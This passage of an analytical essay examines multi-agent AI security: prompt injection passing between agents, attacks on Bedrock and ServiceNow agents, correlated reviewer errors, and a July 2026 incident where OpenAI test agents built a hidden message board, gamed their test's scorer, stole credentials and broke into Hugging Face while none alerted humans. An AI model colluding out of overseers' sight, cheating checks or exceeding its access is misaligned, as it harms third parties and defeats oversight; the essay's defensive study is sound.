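The models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better on the same pages. It is hard to guess how much better from the refusal rates, because GPT-4o's refusals helped so little. The frameworks also ran in nearly their default state, so we can learn little from the results about a system with a policy oracle in front of the code-running agent.

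### Defences that stop at the edge of each agent

A developer might respond by securing every agent separately. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* tests this with CaMeL, a version of the Dual LLM design. In CaMeL, the privileged model writes a plan as a program, using only the user's request, so planted instructions can't add steps to the plan.

The researchers gave this protection to an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, all running on GPT-5.2, and asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to e-mail the data to an outside address. The database agent and the orchestrator kept to their plans, but the orchestrator's instruction to the notification agent included the summary, which contained the planted text. The notification agent treated the whole message as coming from its user and planned an extra step that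 e-mailed the data out. The data leaked even though each agent's protection worked as designed. The researchers call this "boundary laundering".

The paper also proves that the problem exists in any hierarchy of two or more agents where some tool returns untrusted data and the agents can pass one tool's results to another. In any such hierarchy, some user request will let the untrusted data shape an agent's plan, even if CaMeL protects each agent individually.

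Its remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels. Instructions travel in one, and the software refuses to put anything in it that came from a tool. Data travels in the other, where the receiving agent can use it but its planning model never sees it. The researchers ran 949 attacks against systems built on each of five models:

| Model | No CaMeL | Each agent protected | Two channels |
|---|---|---|---|
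| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Protecting the agents separately stopped nearly all the attacks, but this is weaker evidence against the paper's argument than it seems. Every attack that succeeded used boundary laundering. The researchers adapted the benchmark's attacks from a single-agent test and didn't design them to exploit boundary laundering, so an attacker who knew about this weakness would probably succeed more than 0.5% of the time.

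The protection makes agents less useful. On a separate benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL in each agent lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and the second channel lowered it by a further 3.2. For the two strongest models, the losses were 13.4 points and less than one. Untrusted data can still determine which of the planned steps the system takes. Because the researchers set no rules about where private data may go, their tests don't cover attacks that alter the content of a legitimate step, such as the address on an e-mail.

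Buckley and Schroeder de Witt give a short proof that a defence needs some record of where text came from. The records agent could read exactly the same words, "export the customer list", in two runs, once from a manager who may order an export and once from a stranger. A deterministic defence that sees only the text and the user's request must treat both runs alike, because it cannot tell who wrote the words. It will either let the stranger export the list or stop the manager from doing so.

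### Requests from fellow agents

If the receiving agent can't tell who wrote an instruction, it may simply trust whoever delivered it. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, reported that 82.4% of language models obeyed a malicious request from another agent, while 41.2% obeyed the same command when it came through direct injection. It's tempting to read this as a request from a peer being twice as likely to work. But the percentages count models, not attempts: 14 of the 17 models gave in to a peer and seven to direct injection. (One of the paper's summary tables lists only six for direct injection, because it classes a small Llama model as resistant.)

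In each test, the researchers tried to make an agent with command-line access install a program that gave the attacker control of the computer. They first put the command in text they gave the agent directly. They then put it in a document that the agent retrieved, and this worked on nine models. In the last test, one agent read the document and asked a second agent to run the command. Eight of the ten models that had resisted the command when it was given directly complied when another agent asked.

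This is decent evidence that a model's refusals in one setting don't carry over to another, but weaker evidence that models trust their peers in particular. In the direct test, the researchers asked the agent to judge whether the text was malicious and to run the command only if it seemed safe. They told the second agent that other agents would call on it to complete operations, which gave it more reason to obey. Gemini 2.5 Flash also showed the opposite pattern, obeying the direct command and the document but not the peer.

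The gap looks even smaller in an expanded version of the study, which tried six wordings of the attack on 18 models. Direct injection worked on 17 models, poisoned documents on 15 and requests from peers on all 18. Nearly all of these models, which date from 2025 or earlier, will probably run a malicious command if the attacker finds the right wording, whoever seems to be asking.

The second agent's permissions made a clearer difference. When Lupinacci and colleagues replaced the command line with a tool that could only test a network connection, direct injection and poisoned documents still worked against three widely used models, because the agent passed the attacker's extra commands to the tool along with the address. In the multi-agent version, the attacks failed against all three because the second agent kept only the address. When the tool had options that could run other programs,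 all three models carried out the attack again. Limiting the second agent to one tool therefore helped only if that tool couldn't run other programs, and a tool's name or stated purpose is a poor guide to whether it can.

### Fourteen routes through one system

*Beyond Single-Model Injection*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, ranks the routes differently. The researchers used six agents that analysed financial documents. They tried 50 attack texts on each of the 14 routes and counted how often an agent acted outside its permitted scope. They tested the four defences separately and together.

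| Defence | Through user input | Through tool output | Through messages between agents | Through the orchestrator's coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety instructions only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Filters at each agent's boundary | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tools limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Detection of unusual messages | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
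| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Messages between agents were more dangerous than direct user input here, as Lupinacci and colleagues also found, but less dangerous than tool output. The ranking depends on the system and the attacks, so the links between agents are not necessarily the weakest point.

With each agent's tools limited to its role, the attack success rate for messages between agents was still 31%, although the paper also reports that these limits blocked every observed attempt to use a tool from outside an agent's role. These results are compatible because a misled agent can still misuse the tools it is allowed to use, skip a compliance check, or pass on a false result. Reading the 31% as the rate at which one agent gained the use of another's permissions would therefore overestimate the attacker's reach.

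The figure for signed messages is harder to accept. Signing cut attacks between agents by 91%, but in the ablation by Safin and colleagues, a signature alone had no effect. The difference may be that their attacker held the key, but a hijacked agent in a real system normally holds its own key too. If the reader in the office assistant passes on a planted instruction, it will sign the message like any other. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* explains its result by saying that injected instructions can't forge a signature, which is true of outsiders posing as agents but doesn't cover a genuine agent that has been misled.

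The rates are also on the high side because the researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3, all from 2024, and reported whichever did worst on each route. The paper's overall rate of 4.2% with all four defences looks like a small error, since the rates in the table average 3.2% when weighted by the number of routes.

### Amazon Bedrock

Security companies have tried similar attacks on commercial platforms. Amazon Bedrock lets customers build a supervisor agent that distributes work to "collaborator" agents. *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents*, by Unit 42, the research team at the security firm Palo Alto Networks, describes attacks on an Amazon sample application that advises people about energy use. The attacker was an ordinary user with access to the chat window. By sending carefully worded requests, the researchers worked out how the application routed messages, which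 collaborators it had and roughly what instructions and tools each one used.

They then got the supervisor to forward a message, unaltered, to the agent that handles solar panels. That agent can open a support ticket when it can't solve a problem itself. It opened a fraudulent ticket requesting a large refund and free credits for the attacker. The permission to open tickets belonged to the solar-panel agent, and the chat user could reach the ticket system only through it. Unit 42 confirmed from the tool's log that the agent had submitted the attacker's exact text. Whether a firm would lose money depends on how it handles tickets once they are opened. A person who reviews refunds would be a trust boundary, like the policy oracle.

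The agents were connected through the supervisor, which could message its collaborators. In an alternative mode, a router sends simple requests straight to a collaborator, so the attacker could reach that agent without the supervisor. Nothing separated the agents during the test, because Unit 42's researchers had left off Bedrock's preliminary screening of requests and its guardrails, which filter what goes into and comes out of the agents. Amazon's security team replied by pointing to the built-in guardrail against prompt attacks, and Unit 42 confirmed that this guardrail stopped every attack the researchers had tried. They found no vulnerability in Bedrock itself.

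That reply is fair, but the guardrail works by recognising hostile text, so stopping these attacks doesn't show that it would stop new ones. Unit 42 also recommends strict checks inside the tools, which would apply whatever text got past the filter. For example, a ticket tool that can't request refunds couldn't be used to request one, even if the filter missed the attack. Unit 42 gives no success rates, so the test shows that such an attack is possible but not how often it would work.

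### ServiceNow

ServiceNow sells software for managing IT support and other internal company work, and its Now Assist product adds AI agents. In November 2025, AppOmni, a security company, reported that an attacker could get one of these agents to call on others, even with protection features switched on. The attacker leaves an instruction in a record. Later, a user with more privileges than the attacker asks a harmless agent to work on that record, and the agent calls on a more capable agent to carry out the instruction. AppOmni calls this second-order prompt injection.

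According to The Hacker News (2025), three defaults made it possible. The platform automatically put agents into the same team, where they could call one another. It marked each agent as discoverable when someone published it. Both available language models, including the default, supported this discovery. An administrator could therefore publish two agents for unrelated jobs and connect them without meaning to. Under these defaults, a map like the one for the office assistant would have an arrow between every pair of agents.

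TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* describes this as low-privileged agents recruiting higher-privileged ones, which leaves out the person whose privileges matter most. By default, the agents run with the privileges of the user who started the interaction, not those of whoever planted the instruction. Suppose a junior employee plants text in a ticket and an administrator later asks an agent to summarise it. That agent recruits a second one, which uses its tool with the administrator's access rights. Checking the administrator's permissions wouldn't stop the attack, because the administrator has them. As in the attack on the staff database by Naik and colleagues, the person whose privileges were used never asked for the action.

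ServiceNow replied that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation to make this clearer. AppOmni, which sells a monitoring product for these agents, recommends requiring human supervision of their actions, disabling settings that let agents override that supervision, and putting agents with different duties in separate teams. Separating them would remove the unplanned links between teams, though agents within a team could still recruit one another.

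The AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted at MIT, lists the finding as research into a risk, not as an incident. Its entry also describes two controls that ServiceNow gives administrators, one for who may discover or invoke an agent and the other for what data the agent may use once invoked. If an administrator sets only the first, the agent may still read far more data than its job requires, and do so for anyone who gets a request to it through an approved agent.

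## Agents that fail together because they share a model

Putting agents in separate teams, as AppOmni recommends, removes links through which one agent could recruit another, but it doesn't stop an attack that works on each agent by itself. Suppose the firm adds three reviewing agents to the office assistant. Each reads every outgoing message, and the mail server blocks the message if any of them flags it. The reviewers never exchange messages, so the security team's map has no arrows between them. But if all three run on the same model, a message worded to get past one may well get past the others.

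Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several components fail, though none of them affects another. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) lists things that AI reviewers may share, including model weights, prompts, retrieved documents and tools. Weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine how a model responds, so agents with the same weights tend to have the same blind spots. A careless line in a shared prompt, such as "approve anything marked urgent by finance", creates the same loophole in every reviewer. If the reviewers all check addresses against one document, an attacker who can edit that document doesn't need to fool any model. A bug in the program that opens attachments could hide the customer list from all three reviewers.

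### Three reviewers with one blind spot

Suppose each of three reviewers misses 10% of attacks. If they miss attacks independently, the chance that all three miss a given attack is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

Now suppose that half of each reviewer's misses come from one shared cause. Then 5% of attacks get past everyone. Each reviewer also misses another 5% for reasons of its own, which is 0.05/0.95 of the attacks that remain. The chance that all three miss an attack is therefore

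0.05 + 0.95 × (0.05/0.95)³ ≈ 0.0501

That is about 50 times the figure for independent reviewers, although each reviewer is as good as before. Adding reviewers hardly helps:

| Number of reviewers | All miss, if independent | All miss, if half of each one's misses are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.26% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.00% |

The number of reviewers is the wrong measure of protection here, because an attack in the shared 5% gets past five as easily as one. The firm would do better to replace the third reviewer with one that misses far more attacks overall but lacks the blind spot. If the replacement missed 30% of attacks, independently of the other two, all three would miss 0.0526 × 0.3, or about 1.6%.

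An analyst who counted the three original reviewers as a single actor would expect 10% of attacks to get through, which is twice the true rate but a much smaller error than counting them as independent. Attackers also choose their attacks deliberately. Someone who finds one that exploits the shared blind spot can use it repeatedly, and someone who can run the same model themselves can search for one without the firm noticing.

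### Programs written separately

The same problem came up decades ago with ordinary software. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The method promises great reliability if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that condition in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

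Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers accepted each version only after it passed 200 test cases, then ran all 27 on a million random cases. Six versions never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 cases, while the paper's formula implies that independent failures would have produced only about 126 such cases. On two cases, eight versions failed at once.

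The students had made the same mistakes without talking to one another. For example, the program had to check whether three points lie on a straight line, and more than one student forgot that the angle at one of them can then be 180 degrees as well as 0. All the common faults found in a preliminary analysis involved versions from both universities, so a shared classroom doesn't explain them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder and lead different people into the same error.

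Knight and Leveson tested one small program and concluded that voting may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. Some supporters of the method objected to the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* they accused these critics of describing it inaccurately.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They made 69 attempts using five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 passed the 200-case screening. In a million test cases, there were 429 on which at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. The most common mistake was to draw a circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them. This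 mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' agents.

When Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and had each group vote, the average number of failures still fell by two-thirds, from 387 for one program to 131 for a group. The share that never failed improved much less, from 56% of single programs to 68% of groups. The groups that did fail were wrong on about 416 cases on average, close to the maximum of 419 for any group. Voting seems to have removed the failures of a few unusually bad programs but not the common mistake.

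### How often language models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, using two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. In the Hugging Face collection (349 models, 12,032 questions), pairs of models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% if they had picked wrong options at random. In Stanford's Helm collection (71 models, 14,042 questions), the figures were 60% and 33%. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job, and again found correlated errors.

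The random baseline is a little low, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Two people who had never met would probably also pick the same wrong option more often than chance. The shared errors are just as harmful either way, but changing models won't help much if the question itself is misleading.

Later measurements have also found strong correlations between models' errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions. The paper gives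 0.1–0.3 as typical for human forecasters, but takes that range from other research, so the comparison is rough.

Averaging several answers from one model cancels out some of its errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examines rough numerical estimates by 15 small models. Repeated answers from one model scattered almost independently around that model's average, but the averages of different models tended to be wrong in the same direction, with correlations of 0.64–0.83 depending on the method. Mistakes in the answer key could make errors look shared, but removing the 5.5% of questions flagged for such mistakes made little difference.

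For reviewing agents, the most relevant measurements come from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, who used models as judges of which of two answers was better. They convert the average correlation between judges' errors, ρ, into an effective number of independent judges:

*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

With three judges and a correlation of 0.56, this gives 3/2.12, or about 1.4. However many such judges a team adds, the number can never exceed 1/0.56, or about 1.8. These are the results on 400 pairs of answers:

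| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten, from five small open-weight models | 63% | 0.18 | 3.75 | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.88 | 90.0% |
| Six frontier and five open-weight models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies, yet they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adding the open-weight models to the six frontier models doubled the effective number of judges, because the two kinds of model rarely made the same mistakes. The three strongest judges still had the most accurate majority vote. The effective number measures how much independent evidence the judges provide, but it doesn't predict accuracy, because weak judges can outvote strong ones. Under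 the firm's rule that any reviewer can block a message, a weak reviewer can't outvote anyone, but it may stop a lot of legitimate mail.

Buying models from several companies helps less than one might hope. Kim and colleagues found that having the same developer raised agreement on errors by only two to seven percentage points, and that pairs of more accurate models agreed more, whoever made them. Still, using different models seems better than using copies of one. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 problems. Voting among programs from different models achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 24–27% for programs from a single model. Varying the prompt made almost no difference, so three reviewers with different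 job descriptions but the same model are probably still close to one reviewer. Nogueira and colleagues also found that stronger models' failures were more distinct from those of other models, which seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' results. The two studies used different tasks and models, so the relationship between model strength and shared failures may not be the same everywhere.

Average correlations can also hide the worst case. An attack gets past the firm's reviewers only if all of them miss it, and *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that the correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often all of them fail. All 67 models Chen tested were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while estimates based on the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from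 3% to 8%. But a team that wants to know how often its reviewers all fail has to count those cases directly.

### Listing which agents can fail together

Computer scientists have long studied how many members of a group can be faulty before the rest can no longer agree on a decision. They usually assume the worst kind of fault, called Byzantine, in which a faulty member may lie and tell different members different things. The classical rule is that agreement is possible only if fewer than a third of the members are faulty. With three members, a healthy one may hear "approve" from one colleague while the other insists that this colleague said "reject". It can't work out which of them is lying. (Secure signatures arranged in advance can allow more faults.)

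The one-third rule treats every combination of faults of the same size as equally possible. A team may know more, for instance that three agents run on one model and could all fail at once. Hirt and Maurer replaced the number of faults with a list of the sets of members that could fail together. In *Player simulation and general adversary structures in perfect multiparty computation* (2000), they proved that members can securely compute a result together, even if one of these sets actively cheats, exactly when no three sets on the list cover the whole group. Byzantine agreement is possible under exactly the same condition. If the list contains every set of *f* members out of *n*, three sets can cover the group whenever 3*f* is at least *n*, which gives the one-third rule.

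Suppose that seven agents must agree on whether to release a payment, and that one model might fail at a time, taking every agent that runs on it. The one-third rule allows at most two faults among seven, so it rules out any arrangement with three agents on one model. The general condition distinguishes between such arrangements:

- **Split 3, 2, 2.** Three agents run on model A, two on B and two on C. The three sets cover all seven agents, so the condition fails.
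- **Split 3, 2, 1, 1.** One of C's agents moves to a new model, D. The three largest sets now cover only 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 agents, so the condition holds, even though three agents may fail together.

This result depends on the list being complete. If the agents on C and D read the same document, and an attacker can alter it, those two agents form another set that can fail together. That set, A's three agents and B's two cover the whole group, so the condition fails again. The condition also fails if one more agent can be faulty at the same time as a model, because two such sets, A's agents with C's and B's agents with D's, include all seven.

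Agents can also follow a voting procedure perfectly and still approve something harmful, as He and Yu (2026) point out in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*. They measure safety by the smallest number of separate faults that could reach enough reviewers to approve an action. If releasing the payment takes four approvals, both splits require faults in two models. Adding an eighth agent on model A would reduce the number to one, because A's agents could then approve the payment by themselves. He and Yu prove that adding reviewers can never raise this number if the required approvals stay the same. A forged invoice that reaches every reviewer counts as a single fault, however many models read it. An agent may still spot the forgery, so the measure is conservative.

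The classical guarantees also assume that non-faulty agents follow the procedure exactly, which language models may not do. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) describes groups of 4, 8 and 16 agents, running on two small Qwen models, that tried to agree on a number by exchanging messages. The groups sometimes failed even when no agent was faulty, and one faulty agent was enough to make agreement collapse. A firm should probably let ordinary software collect and count the agents' votes.

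### What a shared model does and doesn't imply

Models with different names can still fail in the same way. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) calls vendor labels weak evidence of independence, because companies train on overlapping public text, sometimes build on the same base models, and test against the same benchmarks. Two products may be more alike than a buyer could know. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public connection between the two models.

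Copies of a model don't always respond alike, because their contexts differ and most models' output is partly random. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which people tried to hijack AI agents. The organisers reran 2,679 successful attacks and found that many didn't work reliably even on the same model. Attacks on the more robust models, from the Claude and GPT families, worked again at least half the time. So two copies of a model are far from independent, but fooling one doesn't guarantee fooling the other. A newer version of a model can also respond very differently from an older one. The attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against Gemini 3 Pro.

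Most measurements of shared error concern exam questions, forecasts and code, and the results may not hold for attacks. An earlier competition, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), found that models from the same company had similar weaknesses, and that attacks which beat robust models usually beat weaker ones too. A firm that adds a weak reviewer to cover a strong one's blind spots will therefore probably be disappointed. The weak judges tested by Hossain and colleagues made different mistakes from the strong ones, but nobody was trying to fool them. A fixed rule in the mail server, such as a limit on customer records per message, is a safer third reviewer because clever wording has no effect on it.

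Sharing a model also doesn't give agents each other's permissions. If the reader and the records agent run on the same model but have separate keys, an attacker who fools the reader must still get a malicious message through the planner to the records agent. The three reviewers lack this protection because they read every outgoing message.

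## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but the agents had found a place to leave one another messages. Most of them ran on the same model, like the three mail reviewers. No outside attacker was involved, but the agents count as compromised because they pursued an aim their operator hadn't given them.

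Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August: a technical report by OpenAI, and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models independently, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

### Separate sandboxes and a shared repository

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. Each agent had its own target and its own sandbox, with no direct internet access. The agents fetched software packages from an internal repository that all the sandboxes could reach.

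Many sandboxes also used the same credential for that repository, by design. In May, agents in training began using it to leave notes there, without exploiting a flaw. The first note asked for a missing file. By late June, agents had exploited a flaw to become administrators of the repository, and on 4 July their traffic knocked it offline. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the notes, and removed the shared credential from new work. Tests resumed on 7 July.

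By the next day, agents were leaving messages on the rebuilt repository. They no longer shared a key, but they could post using the basic access that let them install packages. An agent stuck on its task asked for ideas, and within a few hours more than 50 agents had joined in. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used this message board and sent over 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI later found that the main model had learned to use improvised channels during training and that training had then reinforced the habit, so erasing the old messages could not undo it.

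The test gave agents a reason to look for help. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, many of which are probably impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

OpenAI's controls on the sandboxes addressed unauthorised outbound traffic, forbidden destinations and poor records of what a model did on the network. These risks are all between one agent and the outside world, so a map of them would have no arrows between agents. But the shared repository connected every agent to every other, provided the agents acted on what they read there. With 1,200 agents, the map would need 1,200 × 1,199 arrows, or about 1.4 million.

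Treating the agents as one and combining their permissions wouldn't have revealed the danger either, because they all started with much the same permissions. A security team that added up the cluster's permissions on 7 July would have found little more than the right to install packages. The group's advantage over a single agent was the number of attempts it could make. Suppose, for illustration, that each agent independently has a one in a thousand chance of finding a working password. Among 1,200 agents, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%. Without a message board, an average of 1.2 agents would end up with a password, but with one, any agent that finds a password can share it with all the others.

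OpenAI had some warning. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier board. On 27 June, after a security alert, responders traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and noticed that agents were using the repository to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't recognise how much the communication between agents mattered. Viewed separately, each agent was cheating on a test, which is common, and it was easy to overlook that the cheating could now accumulate across agents.

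### How one agent's find reached the rest

On the morning of 10 July, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Early the next day, the same agent got a Hugging Face server to disclose internal data. Credentials for Hugging Face's production systems were on the board 26 minutes later. A second agent repeated the technique and posted its version, and hundreds of others dropped their work to join in. That afternoon, another agent became the first to run its own commands on Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours, the agents went from controlling one part of one server to having administrative access across several groups of linked machines.

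An agent could now use access that it might never have found by itself. One running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the less involved of the two models, took a production credential from the board and used it to read ten protected rows of a dataset. Another agent read stolen data that others had already copied to a public page. It never connected to the production servers, so a log of connections to them would not have included it.

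Knowledge also passed from agents that were about to stop to agents that had longer to run. The agent that started the board gave its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. Wijk and colleagues estimate that this newcomer sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Nine of 30 agents they chose at random had at some point received work that traced back to it.

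The agents could look like a single intruder to a defender. Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July and described the work of "an agent" driven by OpenAI models, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Because the agents used the same stolen credentials and stored files in the same outside account, a defender had little evidence to tell them apart, but this hardly mattered for keeping them all out.

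### What the investigators could see

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which turned out to contain roughly 30% of the relevant activity. The final set of about 1,300 covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July. They counted the agents on the board with a simple text search, so that number is fairly reliable. The figure of 700 attackers is less reliable because it depends on how an AI model classified the transcripts.

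Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), far more than three people could read. The researchers therefore left most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the researchers sometimes noticed only much later, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The researchers found no lies in the analysis but weren't confident they would have caught any.

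OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning and withheld details such as the size of their budgets. The researchers say that nothing removed was important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models worth roughly $400,000. They also admit that they made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to keep companies willing to invite investigators. Their investigation did not cover events after 13 July, so OpenAI's account is the only source for the later attack on its own systems and for its response.

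The agents also ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products have. To measure the models' maximum capability, OpenAI had left off the usual instructions, the automatic review of risky actions and the filters that block dangerous cyber work. In later experiments, OpenAI found that using its products' instructions and harness could reduce the tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. The company stands to benefit from that result and describes some of the experiments as preliminary. Even so, it would be a mistake to assume that a firm's office agents would join an attack as readily as these did.

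### Did the agents behave as one actor?

The single-actor model does very well or very badly here, depending on which agents an analyst puts in the cluster.

| Agents counted as one actor | Number | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|---|
| All those started in the ExploitGym runs | Tens of thousands | Under 4% |
| Those that used the message board | About 1,200 | About 58% |
| Those active on the board when the attack began | 533 | Over 90% |

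The first two shares are calculated from the figure of 700 attackers and take "tens of thousands" to mean at least 20,000. Assuming that every agent would join was nearly right for the 533 agents in the last row, which had all been on the board for at least four hours, but very wrong for all the agents that took the test. Wijk and colleagues studied only agents that had come into contact with the board, so nobody knows how many of the others would have joined if they had found it.

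An agent can also join an attack without falling under another agent's control. The researchers had an AI model read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and list their reasons for joining. It found that 97 wanted information about how the test was scored, while only 25 had an assignment from another agent and 21 wanted to help their peers. An agent could have several reasons, and the researchers didn't check the list closely. Most of these agents ran on the same model and were stuck on similar tasks, so they had common causes for behaving alike. Two agents invented personal mailboxes within about five hours of each other, apparently without contact. The board probably turned a shared tendency into a joint attack, but nobody has rerun the tests without the board to measure how much it contributed.

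A few results did require several agents. Each agent stopped running once it submitted its answer, so it couldn't find out by itself how the scoring worked. Some agents near the end of their budgets arranged for information about the scoring to reach the board after they had stopped, although this risked their own results. One of them sent back part of the command that started the scorer. Wijk and colleagues think even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved some of the group's results alone.

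Much of this effort was pointless. On the first night, agents had already worked out how to generate the correct answers without solving the tasks. They didn't submit these answers because they had read that the scorer would check how they got them. OpenAI ran no such check, so the answers would have received full marks. The board spread this false belief as efficiently as it spread passwords, and the attack on Hugging Face grew largely out of the agents' search for ways around the supposed check.

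Other details count against treating the group as one actor. At least one agent recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. Another kept using stolen credentials but chose not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines because that could cause harm. Such restraint was rare, and many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds but joined anyway. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

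Coordination also failed at times. One agent found that another had overwritten its work despite a request to leave it alone. Another agent agreed to an experiment that would probably ruin its own task, then tried to put it off for two hours, and seems to have gone ahead only after a peer pressed it to keep its word. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all 11 of the attack's main coordinators, stopped running at once for reasons investigators couldn't establish, and activity dropped sharply. Treating the agents as one actor hides the fact that some of them matter more than others.

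Some boundaries also held. An agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol obtained temporary credentials for one of Hugging Face's machines and could read information about that machine, but the system refused its attempts to see more widely or to read stored secrets. This agent's blast radius was therefore much smaller than the cluster's. But other agents reached such secrets by other routes and shared what they found. Refusing one agent's requests did not contain the group, because each barrier had to hold against every agent that tried it.

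### A compromise that outlived its agents

Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on 13 July. Six days later, agents in a separate test, running on a different internal model, found signing keys and code that earlier agents had left in readable parts of OpenAI's repository. They used these to become administrators again. According to OpenAI, these agents could create new administrator credentials at any time, so they didn't need to keep a hidden program running.

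No agent from the first group had to be active for this to work. A team that drew the cluster around agents running at the same time, or around one model, would have left out the second group. The map has to include stored files and any future agent that can read them.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer, to ask about its own data. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company began stopping ExploitGym that day. OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents might be the intruders until 20 July, when stolen credentials in the agents' files matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced.

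The responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They blocked ExploitGym entirely, cut the sandboxes' outbound network access, and later removed the package repository from that environment. By 23 July, OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family and locked away the weights, though it found and stopped one more version on 29 July. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the main model and the models derived from it.

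Shutting down a whole model family treats all copies of its weights as a single actor, including copies that never used the board. This was a sensible precaution because training had contributed to the behaviour and OpenAI couldn't quickly tell which versions shared it, but it isn't evidence that every copy was compromised. OpenAI also kept GPT-5.6 Sol available to customers, with the safeguards that the test had left off, although that model accounted for about 5% of the agents involved.

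### Approval from other agents

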